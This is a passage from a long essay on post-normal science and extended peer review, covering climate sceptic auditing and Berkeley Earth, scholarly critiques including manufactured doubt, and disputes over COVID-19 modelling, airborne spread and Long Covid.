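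Some sceptics were delighted with Ravetz's essay, and Mike Smith Enterprises Blog's *Extraordinary Essay on The Fall of 'Global Warming' Science* (2010) recommended it as the thing to read on the affair. Others were furious. Judith Curry, a climate scientist at Georgia Tech who admired the idea of extended peers, recalled that Ravetz "got hammered" on Watts's site. Delingpole (2010), in *‘Post-normal science’ is perfect for climate demagogues*, told readers of the *Spectator* that a Marxist philosopher had given climate scientists permission to abandon objectivity. Delingpole concluded from the emails that climate scientists had gone wrong by practising post-normal science, while Ravetz thought their mistake was failing to practise it.

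Part of the quarrel came from an ambiguity in the term. After his reception on the blog, Ravetz began to distinguish a post-normal situation from post-normal practice, a way of working in such a situation. Scientists can be in the situation without having adopted the practice. Bray complained in Klimazwiebel (2015) that he had used the concept to describe an issue and that others had since turned it into a method.

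In the 2012 special issue, Ravetz wrote that he and Funtowicz had not known what would bring about their extended peer community, but "Now we know: it is the blogosphere". In the same essay he compared climate science to the financial models that failed in 2008 and said that it seemed "to be going down with a whimper". That was a bad forecast, because every year from 2015 to 2025 was warmer than any year before 2015, roughly as mainstream climate scientists had expected.

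### The Lisbon workshop

In January 2011 Ravetz and Ângela Guimarães Pereira, of the European Commission's research centre, brought some of the opponents together in Lisbon. McIntyre, McKitrick and the bloggers Steven Mosher and "Tallbloke" came. Curry, Peter Webster and von Storch came from climate science, van der Sluijs from the post-normal movement, and Fred Pearce and Gerald Traufetter from the press.

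Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate modeller who helped to run the blog *RealClimate*, declined the invitation. Pearce reported in *New Scientist* that Schmidt thought the science was settled and left nothing to discuss. Schmidt denied saying this. He had told the organisers that the real conflict was over what to do about emissions, and that discussing medieval temperatures would not resolve it. His actual objection was a good one, because people who disagree about carbon taxes may still disagree after they agree about medieval temperatures.

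Curry writes in *Lisbon Workshop on Reconciliation* that the participants talked in groups of seven or eight, politely enough that most had little use for the expert in non-violent communication whom the organisers had hired. Curry thought this was partly because few people from either extreme had come. One scientist wanted the sceptics to name a few representatives with whom he could negotiate. They answered that they had no organisation and disagreed with one another. This was true, but it makes it hard to see how such a community could ever accept a result.

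Participants did not review evidence or try to settle any particular scientific dispute. They agreed that researchers needed ways to admit mistakes without losing their reputations, and liked the idea of jointly seeking money for more tree-ring and similar data. Someone proposed a joint statement, but Curry and others objected. The meeting was civil, but most participants were already civil before it, so it achieved little reconciliation.

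### Berkeley Earth

A much better test of outside auditing began in 2010. Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had publicly endorsed McIntyre's criticism of the hockey stick and condemned the "hide the decline" graph. He and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to rebuild the temperature record from scratch. Robert Rohde did much of the analysis, and the team included the statistician David Brillinger, the physicist Saul Perlmutter and, for a time, Curry. The first phase cost a little over $600,000, and about a quarter of that came from a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch, who also funded opponents of climate policy.

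The team dealt directly with the sceptics' main complaints. They said that the existing groups used too few stations, chose them selectively, adjusted the readings and ignored the heat of growing cities. Berkeley Earth used more than 36,000 stations, about five times as many as the others, and modelled each reading roughly as

$$d_i(t) = \theta(t) + b_i + W_i(t) + \text{error},$$

where $\theta(t)$ is the average land temperature at time $t$, $b_i$ is the normal difference between station $i$ and that average, and $W_i(t)$ is the local weather. The computer finds the values of $\theta$ and $b_i$ that fit all the readings best and uses neighbouring stations to estimate the weather.

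Stations move, though, and a move can look like a change in climate. Suppose a place warms steadily by 1 °C over a century, but after fifty years the station moves to a spot that is 1 °C cooler. A straight line fitted to the whole record would show half a degree of cooling. The other groups estimated the size of the jump and corrected for it, the kind of adjustment sceptics distrusted. Berkeley Earth cut the record in two at the jump and gave each part its own $b_i$. Each part then shows the true warming of 1 °C per century, and nobody has to decide how large the correction should be.

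Watts announced in March 2011 that he would accept whatever result the team produced, even if it proved him wrong. That October the team reported that the land had warmed by about 0.9 °C since the 1950s, very close to what the existing records showed. Stations far from any town showed at least as much warming as the full set. Watts rejected the work, complaining that the team had publicised it before peer review and had used sixty years of data to judge station quality when his own survey supported only thirty. The second complaint had some merit, but it concerned one of the team's papers and did not explain away the main result.

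Muller went further in July 2012 and declared that humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming. He relied largely on how well a curve combining carbon dioxide with volcanic eruptions fitted the temperature record. Curry thought this far too simple and had declined to put her name to the paper. She had a point, because a good fit cannot by itself rule out other causes, but the usual case for human responsibility rests on much more than a fit.

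Berkeley Earth shows that outsiders with money and skill can check a contested record, and that some will report a result they did not expect. It is weaker evidence for an extended peer community in Funtowicz and Ravetz's sense, because its members were mostly physicists and statisticians from a leading university, reviewing work in a neighbouring field. They also relied on many of the same thermometers as the existing records. The World Meteorological Organization now uses their record alongside the ones they set out to check.

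### What the auditors got right and wrong

Access to data improved most. In June 2011 the Information Commissioner ordered the University of East Anglia to release station data to an Oxford physicist who had asked for it. A month later the university published the data from more than 5,000 stations, withholding only 19 in Poland. Volunteer programmers had meanwhile rewritten NASA's temperature software in a clearer programming language and found some minor bugs, which made no real difference to the results.

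McIntyre found a more visible mistake in 2007. NASA's temperature record for the United States jumped at January 2000, where the agency had switched between two versions of the data. NASA corrected the record within days, lowering its US figures from 2000 onward by about 0.15 °C. The country covers about 2 per cent of the Earth's surface, so the global average changed by only about 0.003 °C.

The auditors also improved some statistical methods. In 2009 Eric Steig and colleagues estimated how much Antarctica had warmed since the 1950s by combining data from a few weather stations and satellites. Four critics published a reanalysis in the *Journal of Climate* that found about half as much warming for the continent, most of it on the peninsula. They included McIntyre and the engineer Jeff Condon, whose blog had carried one of the first links to the emails. The review of their paper became bitter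 because Steig was one of the referees. One reader of Curry's blog wished that the two groups had written a joint paper, while another thought they were "getting the kinks out" of a new method. In 2012 other researchers repaired the long record from Byrd Station in central West Antarctica and found faster warming there than either group had estimated.

Watts's own project had a similar outcome. Hundreds of volunteers photographed American weather stations and found many beside car parks, air conditioners and other sources of heat. This was useful information that the official agencies had not collected. Watts expected it to show that poor siting had exaggerated the warming. But in 2011 he co-wrote a paper which found that badly placed stations overstated the rise in night-time lows and understated the rise in daytime highs, and that the two errors nearly cancelled in the average. The volunteers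 were right that many stations were badly placed, but it took a statistical comparison to find out how much this affected the measured warming.

Some critics used openness mainly to make accusations. Douglas Keenan, a British mathematician, alleged fraud in a 1990 paper's account of the histories of some Chinese weather stations. RealClimate (2010) objected that he had used information obtained under the law as "ammunition for baseless accusations" instead of examining the science. The American university that employed the accused scientist found no misconduct. Schmidt wrote that two critics who had replied to his papers made "a couple of valid points", but that much of their drafts was wrong or irrelevant. He was hardly a neutral judge, but a few good points among many bad ones would not be unusual in outside review, and someone has to read them all.

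The critics did not always follow the rules they demanded of others. A climate scientist writing at RealClimate (2011) had asked for the code behind a study linking the sun to climate and been refused. The same scientist had asked some Norwegians for the methods behind their claim that climate models failed to reproduce recent trends, and got no useful answer. The blogs were also a poor place to settle such arguments. Metcalfe (2020), in *Chanting to the choir*, studied the comments on two climate blogs with opposite views and called the result a "dialogical failure". Peer review has its faults, but a journal editor can refuse to publish until an author answers an objection, while a blog author can ignore the objection and keep posting.

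## 1997 to 2025: the objections from relativism and denial

Ravetz welcomed the climate blogs as the peer community he and Funtowicz had been waiting for, which confirmed to some critics that the idea was dangerous. But scholars had criticized the idea long before the email affair, and one of the earliest complaints was merely that it was not new.

### Old wine in new bottles

Peter Weingart, a German sociologist of science, made this complaint in 1997. He discussed post-normal science together with "Mode 2", a rival account in which research increasingly takes place outside universities and close to its users. He argued that both retraced the "finalisation" thesis of the 1970s, which held that outside goals such as better health can steer a science once its basic theory is mature. Post-normal science is new only in name if scholars already knew that social purposes shape research and it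 contains no new way to tell good evidence from bad.

The comparison is a little unfair, because finalisation concerned sciences with a finished theory, while Funtowicz and Ravetz worried about problems where theory is weak. But Weingart was right about evidence, since even the pedigree matrix ranks a controlled experiment above a guess, as any scientist would. Saltelli, who trained in the natural sciences, replies that even if the ideas are old, Funtowicz and Ravetz translated the sociologists' questions into terms that people like him could use. This modest defence is good, but it gives up their 1993 claim that a new type of science was emerging. *An Epoch-Making Change* lists "post-normal science" among several competing names for what is supposed to follow modern science. Schiemann (2011), in *We Are Not Witnesses to a New Scientific Revolution*, grants that research has changed, in some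 ways profoundly, but denies that this amounts to a scientific revolution. A regulator can judge how far to trust a number whether or not there has been one.

Weingart's later criticism is more damaging. In *How Robust Is "Socially Robust Knowledge"?* (2008), Weingart searched the main book on Mode 2 for the meaning of its central term, and found that the book first says it will leave the core of science intact and later calls the core "empty". Votes and certified knowledge give a decision different kinds of legitimacy, which can conflict. Weingart thinks that writers on "democratising expertise" keep restating this conflict in new words, which are popular because they are vague enough to make it look solvable. He is mostly criticising writers other than Funtowicz and Ravetz, who can point to something as definite as a score of zero for validation. But their term "extended peer community"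 is vague too, since they never settled who belongs to it or what happens when its members disagree.

### Experience instead of a stake

In the 1970s and 1980s, the sociologist Harry Collins helped show how much scientists' agreement depends on their social life. He later told Physics Today, in *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, that a larger postmodern movement with "an antiscience flavor" had overwhelmed this early work. Collins and Evans (2002) tried to undo the damage in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. Sociologists had given good reasons to include some uncertified people in technical decisions but no reason to limit participation to them, which Collins and Evans call the "Problem of Extension".

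Their argument applies to Funtowicz and Ravetz, who admit everyone with a stake in an issue to the extended peer community. Having a stake gives people a reason to care about the evidence but not the ability to assess it. Everyone alive has a stake in global warming, so unless some other rule limits the community, it is the whole human population, which cannot review anything.

Collins and Evans propose a rule of relevant experience. They imagine that a group of London financiers bought the Cumbrian sheep farms as a weekend retreat just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would then have held much of the stake but none of the knowledge of sheep. They should have a say in what happens to their property, but they have nothing to add on how sheep take up caesium.

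| Person | Stake in the sheep ban | Relevant experience | Reviews the evidence, by stake | Reviews the evidence, by experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill farmer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Financier who owns the farm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Physicist who has never studied fallout | No | No | No | No |
| Scientist employed by the nuclear plant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

So the farmers were experts without certificates. Collins and Evans consider the phrase "lay experts" a contradiction. Most scientists count as ordinary citizens on any question outside their own specialism. Collins and Evans also separate "contributory expertise", which is enough to do the work, from "interactional expertise", which is enough to discuss it intelligently with the people who do. The farmers lacked interactional expertise, though they had the contributory kind, and might have got further with a sympathetic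 scientist to speak for them. The AIDS activists got a hearing once they had learned the scientists' language.

Their rule sometimes calls for less public involvement. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask of the type used to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that anyone not convinced by this would not be convinced by anything. Specialists pointed out that the organisers had removed the wagon's wheels, which could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse, and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact to pierce the flask. Viewers could not have known that these details mattered. The board had invited the public to watch, and it got their verdict before the critics could be heard.

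The weak point is that somebody has to decide which experience is relevant. Collins and Evans exclude astrologers, who have plenty of experience, but admit to having "almost nothing to say" about the grounds for doing so, except that astrology does not connect with the rest of science. The officials in Cumbria would probably have said that farming did not connect with radiation science either. Specialists may also answer the wrong question. Collins and Evans accept that on mad cow disease and genetically modified crops, the questions put to scientists may not have been the ones that worried the public.

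Even so, their argument is stronger. A stake should give people a say in which harms to study and, as with the dioxin slides, in how bad each mistake would be, but not in counting the tumours. Funtowicz and Ravetz come close to this division when they accept specialists' skill in their usual work, but their definition of the community leaves the division out. Neither rule covers the last row of the table, a person who has both the knowledge and a motive to mislead.

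### Advocates and believers

In 2011 the political scientist Jörg Friedrichs argued that wider review harms scientists. People with opposing politics can both rely on a scientist's advice only while they believe it does not depend on the scientist's own politics. Scientists who enter a broad debate about values come to look partisan, and may become so. Friedrichs compared climate science, where he thought this had happened, with research on whether the world was running out of oil, where researchers had stayed out of such debates and kept their reputation for neutrality. He thought many climate scientists had become "stealth advocates", people who present a political preference as though it followed from the science.

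Funtowicz and Ravetz want scientists to state their values openly, which is the opposite of stealth. *The fallacy of evidence based policy* (2015), which Saltelli co-wrote, rejects the idea that one institution can supply value-free facts for another to use, because producing facts already involves value choices. Friedrichs's comparison is also weak. Climate scientists faced much richer opponents than oil forecasters did, and the forecasters' reputation for neutrality did not make their forecasts accurate. The geologist Kenneth Deffeyes predicted that world oil production would peak around Thanksgiving 2005, but ten years later it was well above its 2005 level.

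John Kotcher and colleagues tested the premise about trust in 2017. They showed each of 1,235 Americans one statement by a fictional climate scientist. The statements ranged from a bare finding to a call for a particular policy, and the scientist's credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Because each participant saw only one statement, Friedrichs may still be right about the long-term effect of campaigning, but a scientist can apparently express an opinion without losing credibility.

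Fergnani (2023), in *Explaining and critiquing the postnormal*, warns that people who adhere to post-normal science without scrutiny risk turning it into an ideology. Fergnani also points out that it both describes how science now enters policy and prescribes what to do about it. Kovacic and Funtowicz accept that it does both. Farrell (2011) had already examined the line between description and prescription in *Snow White and the Wicked Problems of the West*.

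Someone who accepts the theory's description can start to treat its prescription as proven. If experts get a problem right, the believer can say it was only applied science, and if they get it wrong, that they should have extended the peer community, so no outcome counts against the theory. The theory can also mean almost anything. A review, *Where now for post-normal science*, mentions conceptions of it that include a "cure-all" for democratic deficit. Saltelli candidly says that any definition fuller than the famous four conditions can only be subjective, which makes the problem worse.

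Fergnani nevertheless thinks that post-normal science can be rescued with some qualifications, and considers "postnormal times", a later theory about society, much more problematic. The obvious qualification is to treat the 1993 claim that wider review makes science more effective as a hypothesis. If it is right, outsiders will find mistakes that referees missed, and these will be worth the time it takes to read everything else the outsiders send in. The record so far is mixed, but it shows that the claim can be tested.

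### A seat for manufactured doubt

In December 1953 the heads of the main American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss new evidence that smoking caused cancer. They hired a public relations firm and promised to pay for more research. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe the strategy that followed. The companies only had to keep the question open, not prove that cigarettes were safe. An executive at one of them wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, helped a tobacco company distribute research money and later disputed global warming through a think tank he had co-founded. In 1998 a group convened by the American oil industry's trade association drafted a plan that defined victory partly as getting ordinary citizens to recognise uncertainties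 in climate science.

This history supports the most serious objection to post-normal science:

1. Post-normal science calls for wider review when facts are uncertain and values are in dispute.
2. A rich company can make facts look uncertain and can start a dispute.
3. Wider review is open to everyone with a stake, and the company has a large one.

The company can therefore create the conditions for its own invitation by manufacturing uncertainty, because the diagram does not distinguish manufactured uncertainty from real uncertainty. Funtowicz repeats in his online guide that post-normal science does not contest certified expertise "in its legitimate contexts", but the company disputes whether the context is legitimate.

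Other critics object to the philosophy behind the idea. When Saltelli wrote about the problems of science for *The Conversation* in 2016, the philosopher Patrick Stokes replied that such discussions can slide into denying that scientists have any special authority, and that this encourages people to reject climate science and vaccines. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson searched the social science literature and reported in 2020 that climate science had been a popular target in the 1990s for scholars who regarded scientific facts as social constructions. Collins and Evans point out that if science is entirely political, nobody can complain that the tobacco industry falsified the evidence, because it was merely expressing its point of view.

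Kovacic and Funtowicz answer that recognising several legitimate perspectives on a complex problem is different from relativism. That is true, but it only helps if someone can say which perspectives are not legitimate. Saltelli replies to such worries that people can distort any good idea, which is also true but doesn't help much.

A better defence is that the tobacco companies worked out their strategy some twenty years before sociologists began to deconstruct laboratory science and forty years before Funtowicz and Ravetz's article. The companies said that the link between smoking and disease was not yet proven and that responsible people should wait for more research. This argument appeals to the old-fashioned belief that science must deliver certainty before anyone acts, not to the idea that truth is relative. A government that followed Funtowicz and Ravetz's advice on dioxin and based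 policy on the uncertainty itself would have restricted cigarettes long before the last doubt was gone, so the companies would have gained much less by spreading doubt.

Industry can also capture a closed group of experts. From the 1920s to the 1960s, the leading authority on the safety of lead in petrol was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made the additive. Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had learned to measure tiny traces of lead to date the Earth, challenged Kehoe from outside his field. In 1965 Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. A National Research Council panel on airborne lead met a few years later without him. Patterson was a scientist with excellent credentials, so his case supports admitting other disciplines more than admitting the public.

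Letting more people take part in judging AI risk does not remove the industry's advantage. *The fallacy of evidence based policy* quotes the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz, who observed that when each side brings its own experts, the experts cancel each other out and the more powerful interests win. The same would be true of an open meeting. Saltelli admits that large interests can take over an extended peer community, as when industry representatives outnumber ethicists in a discussion of AI ethics.

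Including people who reject established science in an official review can turn out badly, as it did in South Africa. In 2000 President Thabo Mbeki convened an international panel on AIDS and gave about half the places to people who questioned whether HIV causes the disease. The panel's report contained two incompatible sets of recommendations. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the government's delay in providing antiretroviral drugs had led to more than 330,000 deaths. The panel was not the only cause, since Mbeki already had doubts when he appointed it, but it made those doubts look like one side of a scientific debate. The best-known doubter, Peter Duesberg, was an eminent virologist. The Treatment Action Campaign, a group led by people living with HIV, accepted the mainstream evidence and in 2002 won a court order for wider access to a drug that protects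 babies from infection. Selecting members by credentials would have admitted Duesberg rather than the campaign, even though he was wrong, and selecting them by their stake in the issue would have admitted both.

A small official panel can serve the same purpose. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a review of climate science by five critics of the mainstream view, including Curry and McKitrick. The energy secretary had picked them, and they had worked without public notice. More than 85 climate scientists replied with over 400 pages of objections. The most effective challenge was a lawsuit by environmental groups under a law that requires federal advisory committees to be balanced and to meet in public. The department dissolved the group in September.

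Funtowicz and Ravetz were careless about this danger. When they proposed complementary medicine as a type-case in 1993, they wrote that it was growing in spite of "inevitable external opposition", as if opposition were only an obstacle and not a possible form of review. Laetrile, a supposed cancer cure derived from apricot kernels, had won such a following that more than twenty American states legalised it. In 1982 doctors reported a trial in 178 patients that found no benefit and some signs of cyanide poisoning. Promoters objected that the doctors had used the wrong preparation. Funtowicz and Ravetz had people like these promoters in mind when they asked whether those impervious to evidence could be legitimate members of an extended peer community, but they never answered the question.

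### Telling a critic from a denier

A little probability theory suggests an answer. Suppose a critic objects to a study, and we want to know how much the objection alone should lower our trust in it. With $F$ for a flawed study, $S$ for a sound one and $O$ for the objection,

$$\frac{P(F \mid O)}{P(S \mid O)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(O \mid F)}{P(O \mid S)} .$$

Suppose one study in five is flawed. If a critic objects to 60 per cent of flawed studies and 10 per cent of sound ones, the likelihood ratio is 6, and an objection raises the probability of a flaw from 20 to 60 per cent. If someone objects to every unwelcome study, flawed or sound, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20 per cent. A denier, in this sense, is a person whose objections carry no information because they would have objected anyway. The definition does not depend on the person's credentials, politics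 or manners.

Nobody can measure the ratio directly, but some kinds of behaviour are evidence of it. Critics should be able to say in advance what result would change their minds. Saying so is easy, as Watts showed when he promised to accept Berkeley Earth's result and then rejected it, so it matters more whether people accept correction when it comes. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that the Brent Spar, an oil storage buoy that Shell wanted to sink in the Atlantic, contained 5,500 tonnes of oil. It apologised to Shell that September for getting the figure badly wrong, although it continued to oppose dumping at sea. Collins and Evans cite the case as a warning that campaigners make mistakes, but Greenpeace also acted as a good reviewer does by admitting the mistake and keeping its values separate from the measurement.

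Critics should also ask for the same standard of proof whichever way a result points. Hansson regards it as typical of science deniers to demand more certainty from a theory they dislike than any other theory has to meet. People should also disclose who pays them and what they already know. The tobacco companies most clearly failed to do this. They publicly called the link between smoking and cancer an open question long after their own scientists had privately accepted it, and in 2006 an American federal judge ruled that they had deceived the public for decades. Collins and Evans suggest other questions that require hardly any technical knowledge, such as whether a person has made unreliable claims before and whether a claim is suspiciously self-serving.

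These tests can be abused. Kovacic and Funtowicz note that people may regard a participant as illegitimate partly because of past associations, and an institution under attack will be tempted to regard all its critics that way. Hostility is not a reason to exclude anyone. Phil Jones complained that Warwick Hughes only wanted to find something wrong with his data, but someone who is looking for errors can still be good at telling real ones from imaginary ones. The tests also matter less when others can check the argument. McIntyre's point about principal components was correct whatever his motives were, and anyone with the data could confirm it. Motives matter most when we have to take a person's word, and then the same tests apply to the institution's defenders, since a company scientist who would call the product safe whatever the data showed also has a ratio of 1.

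## 2020 to 2022: COVID-19 and the call to follow the science

It can take years to find out whether a critic accepts correction, but in March 2020 governments had days to respond to a virus that scientists had identified only in January. British ministers told the public that they were "following the science".

### The pandemic as a post-normal case

In *Post-normal pandemics*, published that month, nine writers including Waltner-Toews, Biggeri, Funtowicz, Ravetz, Saltelli and van der Sluijs argued that the pandemic met all four conditions for post-normal science. They listed unknowns such as how many people had the virus, how far people without symptoms spread it, and how the public would react to restrictions. They added that no amount of data could settle the "distribution of sacrifice", meaning who should bear the burden of the measures.

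They wanted everyone affected to join an extended peer community, which in a pandemic meant the whole world, and they did not want scientists to have to present a single view. Their most practical suggestion was that governments look for policies that would work whichever scientific interpretation proved correct. Opening a window, for example, takes little effort and helps a great deal if the virus is airborne.

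The essay overstated the disagreement. It described a "total breakdown" of consensus that extended even to virology and genetics. But Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome in January, German researchers had designed a test within days, and few specialists disputed the genome or the test. In a revised version of 27 March, Waltner-Toews and colleagues dropped the word "total".

Their example of success was Taiwan, which recorded only seven deaths in 2020. One reader found the prescription "frustratingly vague" and reasonably asked what made Taiwan's response post-normal. Volunteer programmers there used data released by the government to map which pharmacies had masks. But officials had been checking passengers from Wuhan since 31 December 2019, and a central command ran the response. These measures probably mattered more than the maps.

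Funtowicz and Ravetz republished their 1993 article in spring 2020 with a new foreword. Mechanical Dolphin's *Getting Your Head Around Post-Normal Science* (2020) quotes their view that extended peer communities were already "co-creating new facts" and resisting the hope for "techno-scientific silver-bullets". The vaccines that arrived in December came fairly close to being silver bullets. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that the vaccines prevented more than 14 million deaths in their first year.

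### The Imperial College model

The same college had produced the most influential forecast of the pandemic. In *Report 9*, published on 16 March, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted an influenza simulation in which people meet at home, school, work and in the community. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9 per cent of those infected would die. They estimated that if nobody changed their behaviour, which they considered unlikely, 81 per cent of people in Great Britain would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die. The best combination of measures to slow the epidemic without suppressing it would halve the deaths but still require eight times the available intensive-care beds. They therefore preferred suppression, though they said they had not considered its ethics or economics, and Britain locked down a week later.

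Neil Ferguson, who led the team, told the *Sunday Times* that the program was "all in my head, completely undocumented". In *Jerry Ravetz in Discussion with Matt Finch* (2020), Ravetz called this "quite breathtaking" and said the program had 15,000 lines. *Mind the hubris* (2022) cites an industry average of 1 to 25 errors per 1,000 lines. At that rate, the program would have between 15 and 375 errors. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) was less critical, because the team had worked to a tight deadline and planned to release the program.

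It posted a tidied version that spring. On 6 May Jones (2020), in *Accuracy of COVID modeling code*, asked a mailing list of safety engineers to help find reviewers, having had little luck with earlier models. Researchers in Edinburgh found that a faster way of loading the data changed the forecast by about 80,000 deaths. *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling* (2020) reported that some published graphics did not come directly from any of the posted code. Chawla (2020), in *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts*, records that software engineers called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess", but also that an outsider, Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge, had reproduced the results. Eglen reran the simulation and got numbers mostly within 5 per cent of the published ones. He did not review the epidemiology, so his check did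 not show that the results were correct.

Neither the bugs nor the rerun had much bearing on the famous figure, which anyone can approximate without the program. Great Britain had about 65 million people, so

$$65\ \text{million} \times 0.81 \times 0.009 \approx 474{,}000 .$$

The death rate is the uncertain factor. *Report 9* gave it a 95 per cent interval of 0.4 to 1.4 per cent, which by simple scaling would put total deaths between about 230,000 and 790,000. Epidemiologists with better data could narrow that range, but software engineers could not. The advice depended less on the death rate than the projected death toll did. Even at 0.4 per cent, if demand for intensive-care beds fell in proportion, it would have dropped from eight times the supply to between three and four times, and hospitals would still have been overwhelmed.

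### Five rules for models

On 25 June 2020 *Nature* published a manifesto by 22 authors, Ravetz and van der Sluijs among them. Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020), in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, set out five things to mind:

| Mind the ... | What it asks of modellers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Vary everything uncertain at the same time | Forecasts of irrigated land then differ more than fivefold |
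| Hubris | Stop adding detail when it adds more error than insight | A nuclear waste model had 286 sub-models, but one key input was uncertain by a factor of 1,000 |
| Framing | Fit the model to its purpose and disclose the values in it | A model of beach erosion could easily be made to favour building projects |
| Consequences | Avoid false precision | The 510,000 deaths |
| Unknowns | Admit when no number is available | Anthony Fauci, a US government scientist, told a politician there was "no number-answer" |

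Saltelli and colleagues complained that readers might take the figure of 510,000 deaths as accurate to two digits, although the Imperial team's own test gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000. The complaint is a little harsh, since the report said "approximately", but they could have gone further, because the test varied only how fast the virus spread and kept the death rate fixed.

The manifesto is of little help to a modeller with a deadline. Researchers who later tested the Imperial program properly needed 3,000 supercomputer runs for each scenario. They found that 19 of its 940 inputs mattered most, and that the program magnified uncertainty in them two- to threefold. That work could not have been done in the week before lockdown. But scaling the 510,000 figure to each end of the death-rate interval takes a minute, and would have shown ministers most of what they needed to know about its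 reliability.

### Whether the virus floats

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on Twitter that COVID-19 "is NOT airborne". It believed that the virus travelled mainly in droplets that soon fell to the ground, so it recommended cleaning hands and keeping one metre apart. Within days, Lidia Morawska, an aerosol physicist in Brisbane, and a group of colleagues contacted the WHO. That July she and Donald Milton, an American specialist in airborne infection, published an appeal supported by 239 scientists, many of them engineers, chemists and physicists.

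Part of the dispute was about elementary physics. Medical guidance commonly treated only particles smaller than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as able to float. In still air, a small drop of diameter $d$ falls at a speed of

$$v = \frac{\rho g d^2}{18 \mu},$$

where $\rho$ is the density of water, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ the viscosity of air. A drop of 5 micrometres falls less than a millimetre a second and takes about half an hour to reach the floor from head height. A drop of 100 micrometres takes about five seconds. The line between floating and falling therefore belongs much nearer to 100. Linsey Marr, an engineer at Virginia Tech, worked with a team that included historians to trace the mistake. It seems that earlier writers had confused the size of particle that floats with the size that reaches deep into the lungs, which matters for tuberculosis.

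The WHO conceded in July 2020 that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. Its public website described such spread plainly in April 2021 and began using the word "airborne" that December. The WHO had some reason to be cautious, because measles, the classic airborne disease, spreads much faster than COVID-19 did at first. But Japan's advisers were telling people to avoid closed spaces by March 2020, so a health authority could act on the possibility of airborne spread before anyone had proved it.

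This is the pandemic's best case for wider review, and scientists from other disciplines improved the evidence. In Cumbria, an advisory system with a physics-based outlook had apparently ignored ecologists, whereas here the official specialists were slow to listen to physicists.

### Long Covid

According to early reports, people with mild COVID-19 typically recovered in about two weeks. Those who did not recover began to compare notes online. Elisa Perego, an archaeologist who had fallen ill in Italy, coined the name "Long Covid" in a tweet on 20 May 2020. Earlier that month, a group of patients with research skills had published a survey of 640 people. Their next survey covered 3,762 people in 56 countries and recorded 203 symptoms. The WHO, whose officials met patients in August 2020, issued a definition of the condition in October 2021. Some politicians were slower to accept it. In October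 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, wrote "bollocks" on a document that described the condition.

Patients showed that Long Covid existed, but their surveys could not establish how common it was, because people with lasting symptoms were more likely to respond. Britain's Office for National Statistics used a random sample and a comparison group. In September 2021 it estimated that 5.0 per cent of infected people had at least one of 12 common symptoms three to four months later, compared with 3.4 per cent of similar people without a known infection. It also estimated that 11.7 per cent of infected people would describe themselves as having Long Covid. This figure is higher than 5.0 per cent partly because the list of 12 left out some symptoms, and partly because it is hard for people to tell what has caused their own tiredness. As with the AIDS activists, the patients who influenced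 research most were those who could do some of it themselves.

### The Great Barrington Declaration

On 4 October 2020, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard signed a declaration at a free-market think tank in Great Barrington, Massachusetts. They proposed "focused protection", in which young and healthy people would resume normal life and build up immunity by catching the virus, while society shielded the old and the sick. The next day the three professors met the US health secretary, Alex Azar.

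The declaration's complaint about the harm of lockdowns had merit. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), none of the UK's four governments had looked hard enough at what closing schools would do to children. The plan's weakness was the shielding. Old people depend on carers who live among everyone else, and the declaration gave few details of how to keep the virus from reaching the old. Britain had about nine million people over 70. By the death rates in *Report 9*, some 60,000 of them would die if the virus reached only one in ten. The first good results from a vaccine trial came five weeks after the declaration, so many people who avoided infection that winter would soon be protected without having been infected.

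In March, Gupta's group had published a model in which half the British population might already have been infected. A national survey that summer found antibodies in about 6 per cent of adults in England. A review panel that considered past forecasts would have given her view less weight than one that looked only at credentials.

Francis Collins, director of the US National Institutes of Health, responded by calling the three "fringe epidemiologists" in an email and asking for a "quick and devastating published take down". Thousands of scientists signed a reply that gave proper reasons, but once Collins's email became public, the three could present themselves as victims of censorship. Bhattacharya took over Collins's old job in 2025. In Britain, Gupta had been among the scientists who briefed Johnson on 20 September 2020. The next day, Johnson's official advisers put a short lockdown at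 the top of a list of measures to consider. He decided against it, although the Treasury's opposition probably influenced him at least as much as Gupta's did. England went into a longer lockdown on 5 November.

### What the general public added

Ravetz thought that the pandemic had made everyone a peer. In *Science for a Proper Recovery* (2020), he observed that parents ask whether school is safe, not whether they accept a calculated risk to their child, and that they answer from uncertain facts and their own values. That describes parents well, but making such a decision does not mean they have reviewed any evidence.

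Members of the public knew some things that the modellers had to guess. *Report 9* assumed that 70 per cent of households would comply when a member with symptoms had to stay at home. In British surveys up to January 2021, only about 43 per cent of people with symptoms said they had fully isolated, and people in financial hardship were less likely to do so. The government might have learned this beforehand by talking to a few workers who had no sick pay.

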